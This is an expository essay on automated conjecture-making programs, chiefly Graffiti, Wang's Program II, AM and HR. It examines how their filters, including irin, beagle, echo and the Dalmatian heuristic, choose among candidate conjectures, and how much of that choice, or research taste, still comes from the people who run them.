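# What automated conjecture generators reveal about automating the choice of research problems

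## What conjecture-making programs do and what research taste means

A mathematical conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as probably true but that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Since the late 1950s, researchers have written programs that produce conjectures, called conjecture generators. A program can easily produce any number of statements by combining a handful of symbols in every permitted way, but almost all of them will be false, obvious or pointless. Every conjecture generator therefore has rules for discarding most of the statements it forms. The best-known generator, Graffiti, has prompted about eighty papers, many by mathematicians trying to prove or refute its conjectures.

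Human mathematicians also have to choose among far more open questions than they have time for, and those who choose well get a reputation for good taste. Graffiti's record suggests that a machine can do at least part of the choosing. A sceptic can answer that the taste belonged to Siemion Fajtlowicz, the mathematician who wrote Graffiti, because he decided what the program would examine, what it would throw away and which of its conjectures to publish.

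### Graphs, invariants and the common scheme

Most of Graffiti's conjectures concern graphs. A graph consists of points (vertices) and lines (edges) that join some pairs of points. Only the connections matter, so the same graph can be drawn in many ways. An invariant is a number that depends only on the graph, not on how someone draws it or labels its vertices.

One invariant is the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Another is the average distance over all pairs of vertices, where the distance between two vertices is the smallest number of edges on a route from one to the other. A third is the radius, the smallest number r for which some vertex is within distance r of every other vertex. In a graph of four vertices joined in a row, the six pairs lie at distances 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the average distance is 10/6, or about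 1.67. The radius is 2, because the farthest vertex from either middle vertex is two edges away.

| Graph | Independence number | Radius | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four vertices, an edge between every pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four vertices in a row | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| One central vertex with three neighbours | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Five vertices in a ring | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

These four graphs can serve as an example set, the stored objects on which a program tests its candidate statements. The graph with a central vertex refutes the candidate "the average distance is at most the radius", because its average distance is 1.5 and its radius is 1. The candidate "the average distance is at most the independence number" holds for all four graphs. So does "the average distance is at most the independence number plus one", but this follows from the previous statement, so a filter (a fixed rule that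 discards candidates as false, redundant or dull) can remove it. The program outputs the remaining candidates as conjectures, because testing them on four graphs doesn't prove that they hold for the infinitely many others.

Larson describes the general form of these programs in *A Survey of Research in Automated Mathematical Conjecture-Making*. The computer stores objects O₁, …, Oₙ and can calculate invariants α₁, …, αᵣ for each. Operations such as addition and multiplication combine invariants into terms, so α₁ + α₂ is a new invariant. For any two terms t and s, the expression t ≤ s means "for every object O, t(O) ≤ s(O)", and each such expression is a candidate conjecture. According to DeLaVina in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, the 1980s version of Graffiti used formulas of the types I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K and I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter stood for one of 20 selected invariants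 or the number 1. The last type alone allows tens of thousands of formulas.

Graffiti, which Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s, looks for inequalities of this kind and drops those that fail on a stored graph or add nothing to earlier ones. Well-known mathematicians, including Paul Erdős, have worked on its conjectures, and parts of five doctoral theses are about them.

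Colton, Bundy and Walsh's *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* describes Graffiti alongside two other programs, AM and HR, which also invent concepts. AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, started from 115 elementary concepts such as sets and used 242 hand-written rules of thumb to build new concepts and look for patterns among them. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes), but found nothing new to mathematics. HR, which Colton and his collaborators wrote in the late 1990s, can start from only the axioms of an algebraic theory and uses ten production rules to make new concepts from old ones. In number theory, it found 14 interesting sequences of whole numbers that were missing from the standard encyclopedia of such sequences.

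### Wang's Program II

The logician Hao Wang made the first attempt in the summer of 1958, when he wrote three programs for the IBM 704 computer at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie. He reported the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960). Program I proved about 220 theorems from the opening chapters of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, in less than three minutes of calculation. Program II was his experiment on whether a machine could also "select the theorems to be proved".

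Program II worked in propositional logic, where formulas are built only from letters such as P, Q and R, which stand for whole statements, and the connectives "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if". A theorem of this logic is a formula that is true whichever of its letters are true or false. A machine can check this in a finite number of steps, so Program II could always determine whether a formula was a theorem.

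The program began with every formula of exactly six symbols in at most three letters. There were 651, of which 289 were basic and 362 were basic formulas with their letters renamed. It paired these formulas, with at least one basic formula in each pair, and combined each pair in up to four ways: A implies B, B implies A, A and B are not both true, and at least one of A and B is true. To avoid trivial results, the program skipped a pair if A or B was already a theorem, because the combination would then hold for no interesting reason or merely repeat a simpler statement. It also skipped combinations such as "if A then A", in which one formula fills both places.

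In an hour the machine formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems. A complete run would have taken some 40 hours and covered about half a million statements, still yielding about one theorem for every fourteen. After a few hours there were so many printed theorems that Wang did not try to analyse them. He called the result "disappointing" and blamed his crude principles of triviality.

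A short calculation by Wang shows that the excess of theorems came in good part from the sentence patterns he had chosen before any filter ran. Three letters can be true or false in 2³ = 8 combinations, and a theorem must be true in all of them. If a formula had an even chance of being true in each, it would be a theorem with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. But each of the four ways of combining A and B amounts to an "or" statement, which has a three-in-four chance of being true in each case, and (3/4)⁸ is about 1 in 10. The two principles lowered this only to 1 in 14.

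Larson translates one of the stored theorems into modern notation:

[(P ∧ Q) ∧ R] → [(P → R) ↔ P]

In words, if P, Q and R are all true, then "P implies R" is equivalent to P. The statement stays true without Q. Wang's printed sample also includes the versions in which Q or R replaces the last P, and all three hold simply because any two true statements are equivalent. A better filter would have removed them. Wang expected to find such filters by reading the output himself. The surviving theorems would suggest further principles of triviality, and after enough rounds the program would print either theorems that people already found interesting or many new ones.

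At the end of the paper, Wang proposed a more positive test. He considered counting a theorem as important if it turns up often in a large mass of proofs, but he called this criterion slippery because the proofs might share some accidental feature of form. He thought it "more stable" to call a short formula with only long proofs a "deep" theorem, and a short expression equivalent only to very long ones a "rich" concept.

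The depth criterion fits many famous theorems, which are easy to state and very hard to prove. But how deep a theorem looks depends on what counts as a proof. One of Wang's test cases contained thirteen "if and only if" signs and fitted on a single punched card, yet the complete proof by Program I's method would run to about 16,000 lines. A logician can settle the same formula by counting, because a formula whose only connective is "if and only if" is a theorem exactly when every letter in it occurs an even number of times. The statement therefore looks deep by Program I's method but not by the logician's. Another objection, from Larson, is that the criterion ranks theorems that already have proofs, so it doesn't help in deciding which unproved statement is worth the effort.

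### Taste and the three tasks

That decision depends on research taste, the ability to judge, before doing the work, which questions are worth pursuing. The term has become common in discussions of language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it). In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe taste as what a researcher uses to choose a direction before there is any objective against which to check the choice.

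Wang's experiment separates taste from two abilities that often accompany it in people, establishing whether a statement is true and proving theorems. Program II could establish the truth of every statement it formed, but that did not make the statements worth reading. Wang had also just programmed the same machine to prove 220 textbook theorems, so the problem was not a lack of skill at proof. Conjectures need to be new as well. A program that today printed "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two" would earn no credit, because mathematicians have long known that conjecture. But novelty is not enough, since, as Larson remarks, writing a program that produces new statements is trivial.

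Choosing a problem involves at least three tasks, and a program can do one while people do the others. Choice of vocabulary means choosing the concepts, examples and forms of statement from which candidates arise. Setting the standard means choosing or revising the criteria for a worthwhile candidate. Selection among candidates means deciding which statements to keep once the vocabulary and standard are fixed. In Program II, the machine did the selection. Wang chose the vocabulary by settling on six-symbol formulas and four ways of combining them, and he set the standard by deciding to keep whatever was not trivial. Larson doubts that propositional logic contains any interesting new statements. If that is right, no filter could have made the experiment succeed with the vocabulary Wang chose.

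A hard case tests these distinctions. Suppose someone adds the number of vertices whose degree (the number of edges that meet at the vertex) is a perfect square to a program's list of invariants, and the program outputs an inequality between this number and the radius. Suppose also that the inequality is new, true of every graph, and hard enough to take a good graph theorist a month to prove, but that nobody studies perfect-square degrees and no other result uses them.

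The program chose correctly among its candidates, since the inequality meets all of the program's criteria. The unwanted inequality could be removed either by striking the odd invariant from the vocabulary or by raising the standard, so that one side of every inequality must be a quantity that mathematicians want to bound. The border between vocabulary and standard is therefore not sharp. Colton and colleagues describe the same kind of shift inside HR, in which a measure of complexity first trimmed the output, then guided the search, and later limited which concepts the program could build. But a program could make either change for itself only with some record of what mathematicians care about, which has to come from mathematicians or their writing. Separating the three tasks is useful mainly for tracing where such information entered.

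### Seriousness, relevance and measures of interest

The inequality about perfect-square degrees lacks what the English number theorist G. H. Hardy called seriousness. Hardy held that mathematics should be judged by its seriousness as well as its beauty. In the passage Larson quotes, he says that a theorem is serious if it connects significant ideas, and that an idea is significant if it has natural and illuminating links with many other mathematical ideas. The count of perfect-square degrees has no such links, so even a difficult theorem about it is not serious.

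Larson defines a research conjecture as a new statement whose truth or falsity would help to advance an existing mathematical question. A new formula for the number of primes up to n would qualify, and so would a statement implying that an odd perfect number exists. A perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody had found an odd one when Larson wrote. By this test, neither Program II nor AM made any research conjectures. Graffiti was the first program that did, because it was designed to produce statements likely to be bounds on quantities that mathematicians want to bound.

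Larson prefers this definition to the easier one, that a statement is interesting if it leads to a publication. A researcher might work on a statement as one works on a crossword, or because it is full of novel concepts and will yield a dissertation, and a referee might recommend the paper because its author is famous. These are fair objections to the easier definition, but Larson's own still depends more on sociology than he claims. The mathematical community determines which questions count as existing ones, and Larson's evidence that bounds matter is that mathematicians "seek and publish" them. The definition also works poorly for statements that open a new subject, since there may be no existing question for them to advance. It works best as a test of whether a program contributes to mathematics as it stands, and Larson adds that relevance comes in degrees.

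A program cannot calculate Hardy's criterion or Larson's, so it needs an interestingness measure, a computable score that stands in for how much a concept or statement deserves attention. Colton and colleagues compared the measures in five discovery programs and found six reasons a program might rate something as interesting.

The simplest ground is plausibility, which means that no stored example contradicts the conjecture. One exception refutes a statement in pure mathematics, but a physical scientist may value a pattern that holds in 90 per cent of cases. A conjecture is novel if the program has not already produced it or something that obviously implies it. Surprise depends on how different the two sides of the statement are. HR estimates this from the share of earlier concepts that went into one side's definition but not the other's. Asked what makes a good conjecture, the mathematician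 John Conway answered that "it should be outrageous". Applicability is the proportion of stored examples that a concept or a conjecture's conditions cover. Complexity depends on how many earlier concepts a definition builds on, and programs mostly favour simpler concepts because a person has to read the results. The last ground, utility, is fitness for a task the user has set, such as bounding a particular invariant.

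The inequality about perfect-square degrees does well on nearly all of these measures. It is plausible, new and surprising, it applies to every graph, and its definition is short. Only utility counts against it, and utility is the one measure for which a person tells the program what to look for. But the other five also require someone to decide whether a given result counts for or against a concept. For example, one program might rate the concept of an even prime highly because it leads to the conjecture that 2 is the only example, while another might discard it, by the same measure, because it has only one example. In HR the user also sets the weights that combine several measures into one score. These decisions are part of setting the standard, even when they look like technical settings.

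Colton and colleagues recommend giving a program a definite task wherever possible and building the measures around it. Larson reaches much the same view from the programs' track records, noting that the successful ones aim at statements that bear on existing problems. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of programs, and only two of the five that Colton and colleagues surveyed had added anything to mathematics by then. Their view does fit Graffiti, which produced the kind of inequalities that graph theorists already wanted.

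### Value at first sight and value in hindsight

A program must score a statement as soon as it forms it, before the statement has any history. The ex ante value of a result or question is its worth as people can judge it when it first appears, and its ex post value is its worth as later use reveals it. Colton and colleagues point out that the real interest of a mathematical result may become clear only much later. Their example is Fermat's last theorem, which says that for n greater than 2 no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. If it had been easy to prove, it might have ended up in the appendix of a textbook. It went unproved for more than 350 years, and much of its importance comes from how hard it was to prove, which nobody could have told from the statement when Fermat wrote it down.

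Wang had already observed that a forward-looking criterion of importance that a machine could apply was not easy to find. He thought a machine could in principle pick out the central concepts and theorems from the archive of those that people regard, for good reasons, as important, but he called this "looking backwards". Some programs, including AM and HR, update their scores as they run and raise a concept's interest score when a new conjecture mentions it. The updated scores reflect a little hindsight, but only about the small theory that the program itself has built.

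The same gap makes taste hard to test. Taste is an ability to judge problems in advance, but the obvious evidence of good judgment arrives afterwards. Citations take years to accumulate, and Trehan and Chopra note that they also reflect the visibility of authors and the prestige of journals. The two researchers therefore compared language models' choices with the directions that human authors had recommended for their own projects. The verdict that nobody has reason to care about perfect-square degrees is also a judgment made in advance, and some later theory could overturn it.

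### Poincaré's sieve

Half a century before Wang's experiment, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that no machine could make such choices. His argument appears in the chapter "Mathematical Creation" of *Science and Method*, and the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Henri Poincaré* reprints several pages of it. Poincaré wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical ideas, but the possible combinations are endless and most are without interest. Creation consists in making only the few useful ones, so "invention is discernment, choice". The rules that guide the choice are so fine that they are almost impossible to state precisely, and are "felt rather than formulated". He therefore could not imagine a sieve that applied them mechanically, and concluded that mathematical work "could not be done by a machine, however perfect".

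Poincaré thought the sieve was a sense of beauty. He described long periods of fruitless work followed by sudden insight, once as he stepped onto an omnibus. He explained that the unconscious mind blindly forms great numbers of combinations of ideas, and that only the harmonious ones affect the mathematician's sense of beauty strongly enough to reach consciousness. He thought the useful combinations were also the most beautiful. As evidence, he said that when one of these insights turned out to be false, it would almost always have been elegant if true. If he remembered accurately, the sense of beauty responds to elegance rather than truth, which is another reason to keep taste separate from truth testing.

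Poincaré's hypothesis resembles a conjecture generator. It has an automatic process that makes combinations and a filter that lets few of them through. It also has a counterpart to the choice of vocabulary. The unconscious could not try every combination, so Poincaré supposed that earlier conscious work had set certain ideas in motion, and that the will "did not choose them at random". His account differs from Graffiti's design in the nature of the filter.

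His argument against a mechanical filter is that people cannot state the rule, so no machine can apply it. This does not follow, because a rule that nobody can put into words may still be computable, and a program may be able to learn it from examples. Hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face, yet programs that learn from photographs recognise faces well. Wang gave a version of this reply when he wrote that people had failed to notice how much of their strategy in searching for proofs is mechanizable, because before fast computers they had little reason to spell it out. But he was writing about proof, and he thought selecting interesting conjectures was harder to mechanize.

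Poincaré also believed that the sense of mathematical beauty is inborn, which would leave little to learn. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on education and computing, used Poincaré's main thesis against this belief in *The Mathematical Unconscious* (The Daily Papert). Schools and the wider culture do little to nurture children's mathematical taste. If taste is what matters, this neglect could explain why mathematical talent seems rare, which makes it more credible that people acquire the sense of beauty. Whether a machine could acquire it too depends on what it would learn from. It would need labeled examples of good and bad choices. If people supply the labels, the program adopts their standard, and if the labels come from later success, it learns from hindsight. Papert's argument therefore allows for a machine that selects among candidates, but it leaves open who sets the standard.

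According to DeLaVina, who worked on Graffiti as Fajtlowicz's student, his main interest in automating conjectures was to understand what makes a good one. Each filter he wrote was an attempt to state what Poincaré thought people could only feel. More than half of the early program consisted of rules for deleting trivial or otherwise uninteresting conjectures. Even so, one of his two main reasons for not announcing more of the surviving conjectures was that "I can't estimate their value".

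## What Graffiti's filters decide

Fajtlowicz could not measure the value of a conjecture, but he wrote filters to remove those that were pointless in any of several ways he could identify. The 1980s version of Graffiti formed every inequality of its permitted types, kept those that held for all the stored graphs, and then deleted the dull ones. The version he designed around 1991 works on one chosen invariant at a time and accepts a bound only if it improves on those already listed.

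### The rules of the 1980s version

For her history of the program, DeLaVina ran the old version again on 164 connected graphs and 19 invariants. It found 52 inequalities of the simplest form, I ≤ J, that held for every stored graph. A rule called irin then deletes any inequality that follows from others by transitivity. For example, if the radius is at most the independence number, and the independence number is at most some third quantity, irin deletes the inequality stating that the radius is at most that quantity. Irin reduced the 52 inequalities to 23.

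DeLaViña counted six of the 23 as interesting. Three had easy proofs, and one was open as far as she knew. The other two were theorems that had started as Graffiti conjectures: the radius and the average distance are each at most the independence number. The average distance conjecture is number 2 on Fajtlowicz's list. DeLaViña and Waller recount in *Spanning Trees with Many Leaves and Average Distance* (2008) that Fajtlowicz and Waller first proved that the average distance is less than the independence number plus one, and that in 1988 Fan Chung proved the conjecture itself and showed that the two quantities are equal only for complete graphs, which have an edge between every pair of vertices.

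Irin can follow a chain of inequalities only through invariants in the database. One of the easy conjectures that survived was that the diameter, the largest distance between two vertices, is at most the bipartite number, the largest number of vertices one can pick and divide into two groups with no edge inside either group. A stronger statement is true, with the length of a certain kind of path in between. Irin would have used it to delete the weaker one if the path invariant had been among the 19 in the database.

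The rule cncl simplifies the list of sums by deleting I ≤ J + K if I is always at most J or always at most K, because the extra term only weakens the statement. When DeLaVina added all sums of two different invariants to the database, 4,214 inequalities held. Cncl left 152 of them, and irin cut these to 115. As she describes it, cncl is rather crude, since it also deletes I + J ≤ K + L whenever I is at most K, even if J is sometimes larger than L, in which case the inequality may be far from obvious.

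It also fails to remove some conjectures that a graph theorist can see at once are true. One that survived was "the diameter is at most the independence number plus the radius". The diameter is never more than twice the radius, and the radius is never more than the independence number, so the statement follows directly. Fajtlowicz noticed this when DeLaVina sent him the output, though he thought it would be interesting to know when the two sides are equal.

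Beagle is based on the idea that a conjecture is more likely to be interesting if it relates unlike concepts. The program arranged the names of its invariants in family trees and measured how far apart two names were. The minimum degree and the maximum degree, for example, are two steps apart. The user sets a minimum distance, and beagle rejects any inequality whose two sides are closer than that. DeLaVina tried it on the 23 conjectures that had passed irin. A minimum distance of 5 left ten, including four of the six she found interesting, and the two interesting ones it rejected were both easy to prove. A minimum of 6 left only three conjectures, and a minimum of 8 left none.

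At the right setting, beagle picked out the better conjectures fairly well in this one small test. But it measured unlikeness entirely from names that a person had typed. By the time of the demonstration, the names no longer followed the old convention, and DeLaVina had to change all 19 in a text editor before the rule would work.

Echo is a filter for conjectures about a special class of graphs. The user names the class and a wider class that contains it, and echo rejects any inequality that also holds for the stored graphs of the wider class. DeLaVina chose triangle-free graphs, in which no three vertices are all joined to one another, within the class of connected graphs. Of the 63 inequalities that held for the stored triangle-free graphs, irin and echo left three. Two were false. The third compared the maximum degree with the largest number of mutually unjoined neighbours of any vertex.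 These two numbers can differ in other graphs, so the conjecture does depend on the absence of triangles. But it is trivial, because no two neighbours of a vertex in a triangle-free graph can be joined, which makes the numbers equal.

The touch number of an inequality is the number of stored graphs for which its two sides are equal. DeLaVina found a command in the old code that sets a minimum touch number, although neither the help menu nor Fajtlowicz's papers mention it. In *Graffiti.pc*, a paper on the successor program she wrote in 2001, she reports that in her experience conjectures with a high touch number are usually correct.

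The touch number is a less convincing guide to quality. Chung's theorem holds with equality only for complete graphs, so its touch number is the number of complete graphs in the example set. If the program stored every connected graph with two to ten vertices, of which there are millions, the touch number would be 9. A user who required equality in one per cent of those examples would lose the conjecture that Chung proved, which is one of Graffiti's best known.

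### From 1,574 inequalities to nine

In her longest demonstration of the old version, DeLaVina applied several of these filters in sequence. She returned to triangle-free graphs with 128 invariants, which the program reduced to 117 by removing duplicates. The first run produced many false conjectures, so she found nine counterexamples, added them to the example set and ran the program again.

This time 1,574 inequalities held for all the stored triangle-free graphs. The Irin filter reduced them to 342, and the echo filter then cut those to 94. DeLaVina reduced the list to 61 by requiring a touch number of at least 9. She calls that figure arbitrary and chose it because it was about a tenth of the 90 or so triangle-free graphs in the database.

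Most of the 61 were false. DeLaVina tested them on about 22,500 small triangle-free graphs and refuted 42, using only 25 graphs with at most ten vertices each. Of the other 19, two were easy to prove and eight were trivially true. She listed the remaining nine as conjectures. One of these was that the radius is at most the number of vertices that have the most common degree. Graffiti had already made this conjecture in the 1980s, and Shui-Tain Chen, a doctoral student, had disproved it in April 1988. None of DeLaVina's test graphs was a counterexample to it.

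DeLaVina warns that the run was not typical. Fajtlowicz used fewer invariants, and he usually added one counterexample at a time before running the program again because he thought he learned more that way, so his own output probably contained fewer false statements. Brewster, Dinneen and Faber (1995), in *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti*, tested about 200 of the program's conjectures on all graphs with up to ten vertices and refuted just over 40. That is roughly a fifth, compared with more than two thirds in DeLaVina's run, but it is still a large share to be refuted by such small graphs.

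The eight trivial truths are more informative about the filters, because a larger example set would have removed the false conjectures but can't remove a true one. More examples also wouldn't make some of the nine conjectures that DeLaVina listed any less odd. One of them is that dividing the number of vertices by the largest degree in the complement (the graph obtained by swapping edges and non-edges) leaves a remainder no greater than the length of the longest cycle without shortcuts. It had passed irin, echo and the touch threshold, the same tests that a conjecture about the independence number would have to pass.

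### The Dalmatian heuristic

In 1990 Fajtlowicz began to let the program build algebraic expressions of any size, so it could no longer list all the true inequalities before filtering them. An interim version called Forever still relied on beagle and echo. When DeLaVina reran it, it produced 374 conjectures in about an hour. Fajtlowicz then reversed the procedure with a new rule, the Dalmatian heuristic, under which the program first checks whether a statement adds anything and only then whether it seems to be true.

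The user picks an invariant x and asks for bounds on it, say lower bounds. Suppose the list already contains x ≥ ℓ₁, …, x ≥ ℓᵣ. The program accepts a new candidate x ≥ ℓ if it passes two tests:

- Informativeness: ℓ(O) > max{ℓ₁(O), …, ℓᵣ(O)} for at least one stored object O.
- Truth so far: ℓ(O) ≤ x(O) for every stored object O.

For upper bounds, the inequalities are reversed and the minimum replaces the maximum. Larson and Van Cleemput (2015), in *Automated Conjecturing I*, describe a new implementation that applies the truth test first. The order doesn't change which candidates pass, since each must pass both tests, but it can save time. When DeLaVina used her successor program to look for bounds on the bipartite number, it checked for improvement on about 200 graphs and for truth on about 40,000 others, so testing for improvement first avoids checking 40,000 graphs for a bound that adds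 nothing. The documentation for TxGraffiti, a current successor, gives the same two tests in *Dalmatian Acceptance Heuristic*.

Fajtlowicz summed up the idea as the principle of the strongest conjecture, by which a program should always put forward the strongest statement that no known example refutes. A bound counts as "strongest" and gets onto the list if it beats all the others on a single stored object, though it may be much weaker than they are everywhere else.

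After each acceptance, the program revises the list. In Larson and Van Cleemput's version, a bound stays only if it beats every other bound on the list for at least one stored object. Only one bound can do this for any given object, so the list can't have more bounds than there are stored objects. Graffiti keeps the discarded bounds in a second list. Larson explains that if someone refutes a bound on the main list, the program goes back to the discarded ones before forming new ones.

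The Dalmatian heuristic makes most of the old rules unnecessary. A bound that follows by transitivity from an earlier one can't improve on it for any graph, so irin is redundant, and DeLaVina found that cncl and beagle would rarely have helped. Only echo remains in use. Replacing beagle also changed the standard slightly. Larson points out that beagle rejected any inequality between closely related expressions, whereas the Dalmatian heuristic accepts one if it is informative.

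The program stops when, for every stored object, some bound on the list gives exactly the right value, a condition named "Bingo" in the code. The list then amounts to a further conjecture, that the bounded quantity always equals the largest of the listed lower bounds. This conjecture can be a wild guess. Larson and Van Cleemput illustrate the procedure with lower bounds on the number of primes up to x, using only the numbers 5 and 16 as examples. There are three primes up to 5 and six up to 16. The ninth candidate is the number of different prime factors of x plus the number of its divisors, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 for 5 and 1 + 5 = 6 for 16. Both values are exact, so the program stops. But the formula also gives 3 for x = 2, and there is only one prime up to 2.

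With larger example sets, the program may take a long time to reach Bingo. DeLaVina's search for bounds on the bipartite number ran for about 70 hours and accepted 16 conjectures, but about 60 of the 200 graphs still had no exact bound. A person can read 16 conjectures, whereas Wang's Program II and Forever both produced too many to read. DeLaVina's co-author, Bill Waller, asked for a conjecture that the program had discarded in favour of better bounds. He had been working on it and had proved a slightly weaker version, so for him, at least, a bound could be worth studying after it had stopped being the best for any stored graph.

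### A worked example with four graphs

The four small graphs from the previous section show how much the Dalmatian heuristic's decisions depend on what else is stored in the computer. In this example, which illustrates the heuristic and is not a record of anything Graffiti did, the aim is to find lower bounds on the independence number, α.

| Invariant | Path P₄ | Star K₁,₃ | Cycle C₅ | Complete graph K₄ |
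|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number α | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Radius | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average distance | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Vertices of degree one | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose "α ≥ radius" is the only bound on the list and the next candidate is "α ≥ average distance", which Chung later proved. The average distance is smaller than the radius for the path and the cycle, equal to it for the complete graph, and larger only for the star (1.5 against 1). The candidate is informative because of the star, and it holds for all four graphs, so the program accepts it. The radius bound stays too, because it is still the better bound for the path and the cycle.

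Without the star, the program would reject the candidate, because the average distance never exceeds the radius on the other three graphs. In fact, it would stop before reaching the candidate, because the radius equals α on all three graphs and the Bingo condition already holds. It would conjecture that the independence number of a graph always equals its radius, which the star disproves.

Now suppose the star is back and the program has one more invariant, the number of vertices of degree one. The bound "α ≥ number of degree-one vertices" holds for all four graphs and is exact for the path and the star. With this bound and the radius bound on the list, the best available values are 2, 3, 2 and 1, which equal α for every graph. The average distance can't improve on any of them, so the program rejects it again. If it had already been on the list, the program would now move it to the store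 of discarded bounds.

The bound that displaces Chung's theorem here is much easier to prove. If two vertices of degree one are adjacent, they have no other neighbours and are cut off from the rest of the graph. This cannot happen in a connected graph with at least three vertices, so the degree-one vertices form an independent set, which proves the bound. By contrast, DeLaViña and Waller describe the existing proofs of Chung's theorem as "rather unwieldy". The easier bound fails without the condition on size, since a graph with two vertices and one edge has two vertices of degree one but an independence number of 1.

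If someone adds that two-vertex graph as a counterexample, the program drops the bound on degree-one vertices and restores the average-distance bound. Storing K₄ with one edge removed would also restore it, because that graph has radius 1, no vertices of degree one and an average distance of 7/6, which exceeds both of the other bounds.

One graph or one extra invariant changed whether the program kept Chung's theorem, though the theorem remained just as true and as hard to prove. With hundreds of graphs, deleting one would change the result less often, but the test would still compare the theorem with whatever the computer had stored.

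### Strength without importance

Graffiti's filters therefore automate part of choosing among candidate conjectures. They find statements that are strong and not redundant, relative to a given list of bounds, set of examples and vocabulary. Mathematicians do this too when they ask whether a new bound ever improves on the old ones, but a program can do it for far more candidates.

Researchers can also bring the list closer to what mathematicians already know. At the suggestion of the mathematician Barry Mazur, Larson and Van Cleemput added proved theorems to the list before starting the program, so that a new bound would have to beat them on at least one graph. This guards against rediscovering the listed theorems, but the program can still rediscover others. For the independence number, they entered four known lower bounds, but they estimate that at least 50 bounds of various kinds have been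 published.

No filter in Graffiti represents a statement's importance, its difficulty or its links to open questions. *What Forms Do Interesting Conjectures Have in Graph Theory?* (Hansen, Aouchiche and colleagues, 2005) collects seven proposed criteria for an interesting conjecture, some of which closely match Graffiti's rules. Beagle uses distance between concepts, the Dalmatian heuristic uses information content, and sharpness, in its weaker sense, means having a touch number above zero. The list also includes centrality (involving the main concepts of graph theory) and problem solving (answering a question that people in the field have posed), but Graffiti computes neither.

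Larson and Van Cleemput's program produced two bounds that show what is missing. One concerns the number of ways to write an even number x as a sum of two primes. From the single example x = 4, the program conjectured that the number of ways is at least 1 divided by the number of digits of x. Larson and Van Cleemput note that this bound is of little use for prediction. But the number of ways is a whole number, so if it is greater than zero, it is at least 1. The conjecture is therefore true exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is.

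The other bound concerns the domination number of a graph, the smallest number of vertices one can choose so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour. The program conjectured that it is at least 1 divided by the radius. This is trivial because the domination number is always at least 1 and the fraction is never more than 1. Yet the bound is exact for a star, where one vertex is enough, while the competing bound "radius minus one" gives 0.

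Both conjectures have the same form, and each made its list because it was exact for some very simple object. The program could not distinguish a restatement of Goldbach's conjecture from a triviality. Larson and Van Cleemput asked for lower bounds on the number of prime sums because they knew that any positive bound would settle Goldbach's conjecture, so they had chosen an important problem before the program generated any candidates.

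The same tests produce conjectures that nobody pursues when the chosen quantities don't interest mathematicians. In geometry, for example, Graffiti conjectured that the line bisecting an angle of a triangle is never longer than the line from the same corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. None of its geometry conjectures led to research. Larson and Van Cleemput's main explanation is that mathematicians were not looking for bounds on either length.

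A person who knows which question matters can add a filter for it. Larson and Van Cleemput did this when they were looking for upper bounds on the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. The Dalmatian heuristic had left them with 71 conjectures, too many to expect an expert to read. They wanted bounds that might help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is known to be equivalent to the error being at most √x ln x. So they required each conjectured bound to be no larger than √x ln x for every whole number from 3 to a million, which left three conjectures.

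## What people chose for Graffiti: invariants, examples, targets and publication

Larson and Van Cleemput turned a judgment of importance into a filter by requiring their bounds to be good enough for the Riemann hypothesis. Fajtlowicz and his students seldom did this. They influenced Graffiti's output mainly by choosing which invariants to include, which graphs to add between runs, when to stop, and which conjectures to show other mathematicians.

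### The table of invariants and graphs

Graffiti's filters work on a table that lists the value of each invariant for each stored graph. A separate program, Algernon, builds the table. According to DeLaVina, Fajtlowicz split the code in two because it had outgrown the computer's memory. The split also happens to separate the choice of vocabulary from the selection among candidate conjectures. In Algernon, people wrote a procedure for every invariant and, for most graphs, a short piece of code with a switch to include or exclude the graph. The conjecture-making code receives only the resulting numbers.

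In 1986 Graffiti could compute about 60 invariants, and Fajtlowicz chose 20 of them for the conjectures in his first paper on the program. Computer memory later limited its table to about 200 invariants and 200 graphs, but he rarely used more than 80 graphs in one session.

Because the conjecture-making code handles only numbers, Fajtlowicz could test it on another subject by replacing the table. In the spring of 1990, he and two graduate students, DeLaVina and Timor Sever, began writing code for polygons and their measurements. By the summer, the 1980s version was producing the geometry conjectures that never led to research.

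For conjectures in chemistry, an outside expert chose the examples. Fullerenes are hollow carbon molecules whose atoms form a cage of pentagons and hexagons, so chemists can treat them as graphs. In *On The Representation and Characterization of Fullerene C60*, Fajtlowicz (2003) thanks the chemist Darko Babić for sending ten fullerenes he considered most likely to be stable, and nine others of matching size. The echo filter could then reject any inequality that also held for the nine. The conjectures about stable fullerenes depended on Babić's judgment of which molecules were stable, and Fajtlowicz warned that stability was still a matter of "guesswork and speculation".

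One of these conjectures was that a stable fullerene with n atoms has an independence number of n/2 − 6, or 24 for the 60-atom molecule. Larson reports that a Graffiti conjecture led him and Fajtlowicz to discover that a low independence number was the best known predictor of a fullerene's stability. Babić had chosen the molecules to compare, but the link between stability and the independence number was new.

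A gap in the example set could let several false conjectures through at once. Eleven of the conjectures that Brewster and colleagues tested failed on only one of the small graphs they checked. Six of the eleven failed on the same graph, two vertices joined by an edge, which was missing from Graffiti's database. Brewster and colleagues suggest repairing these six by requiring at least three vertices.

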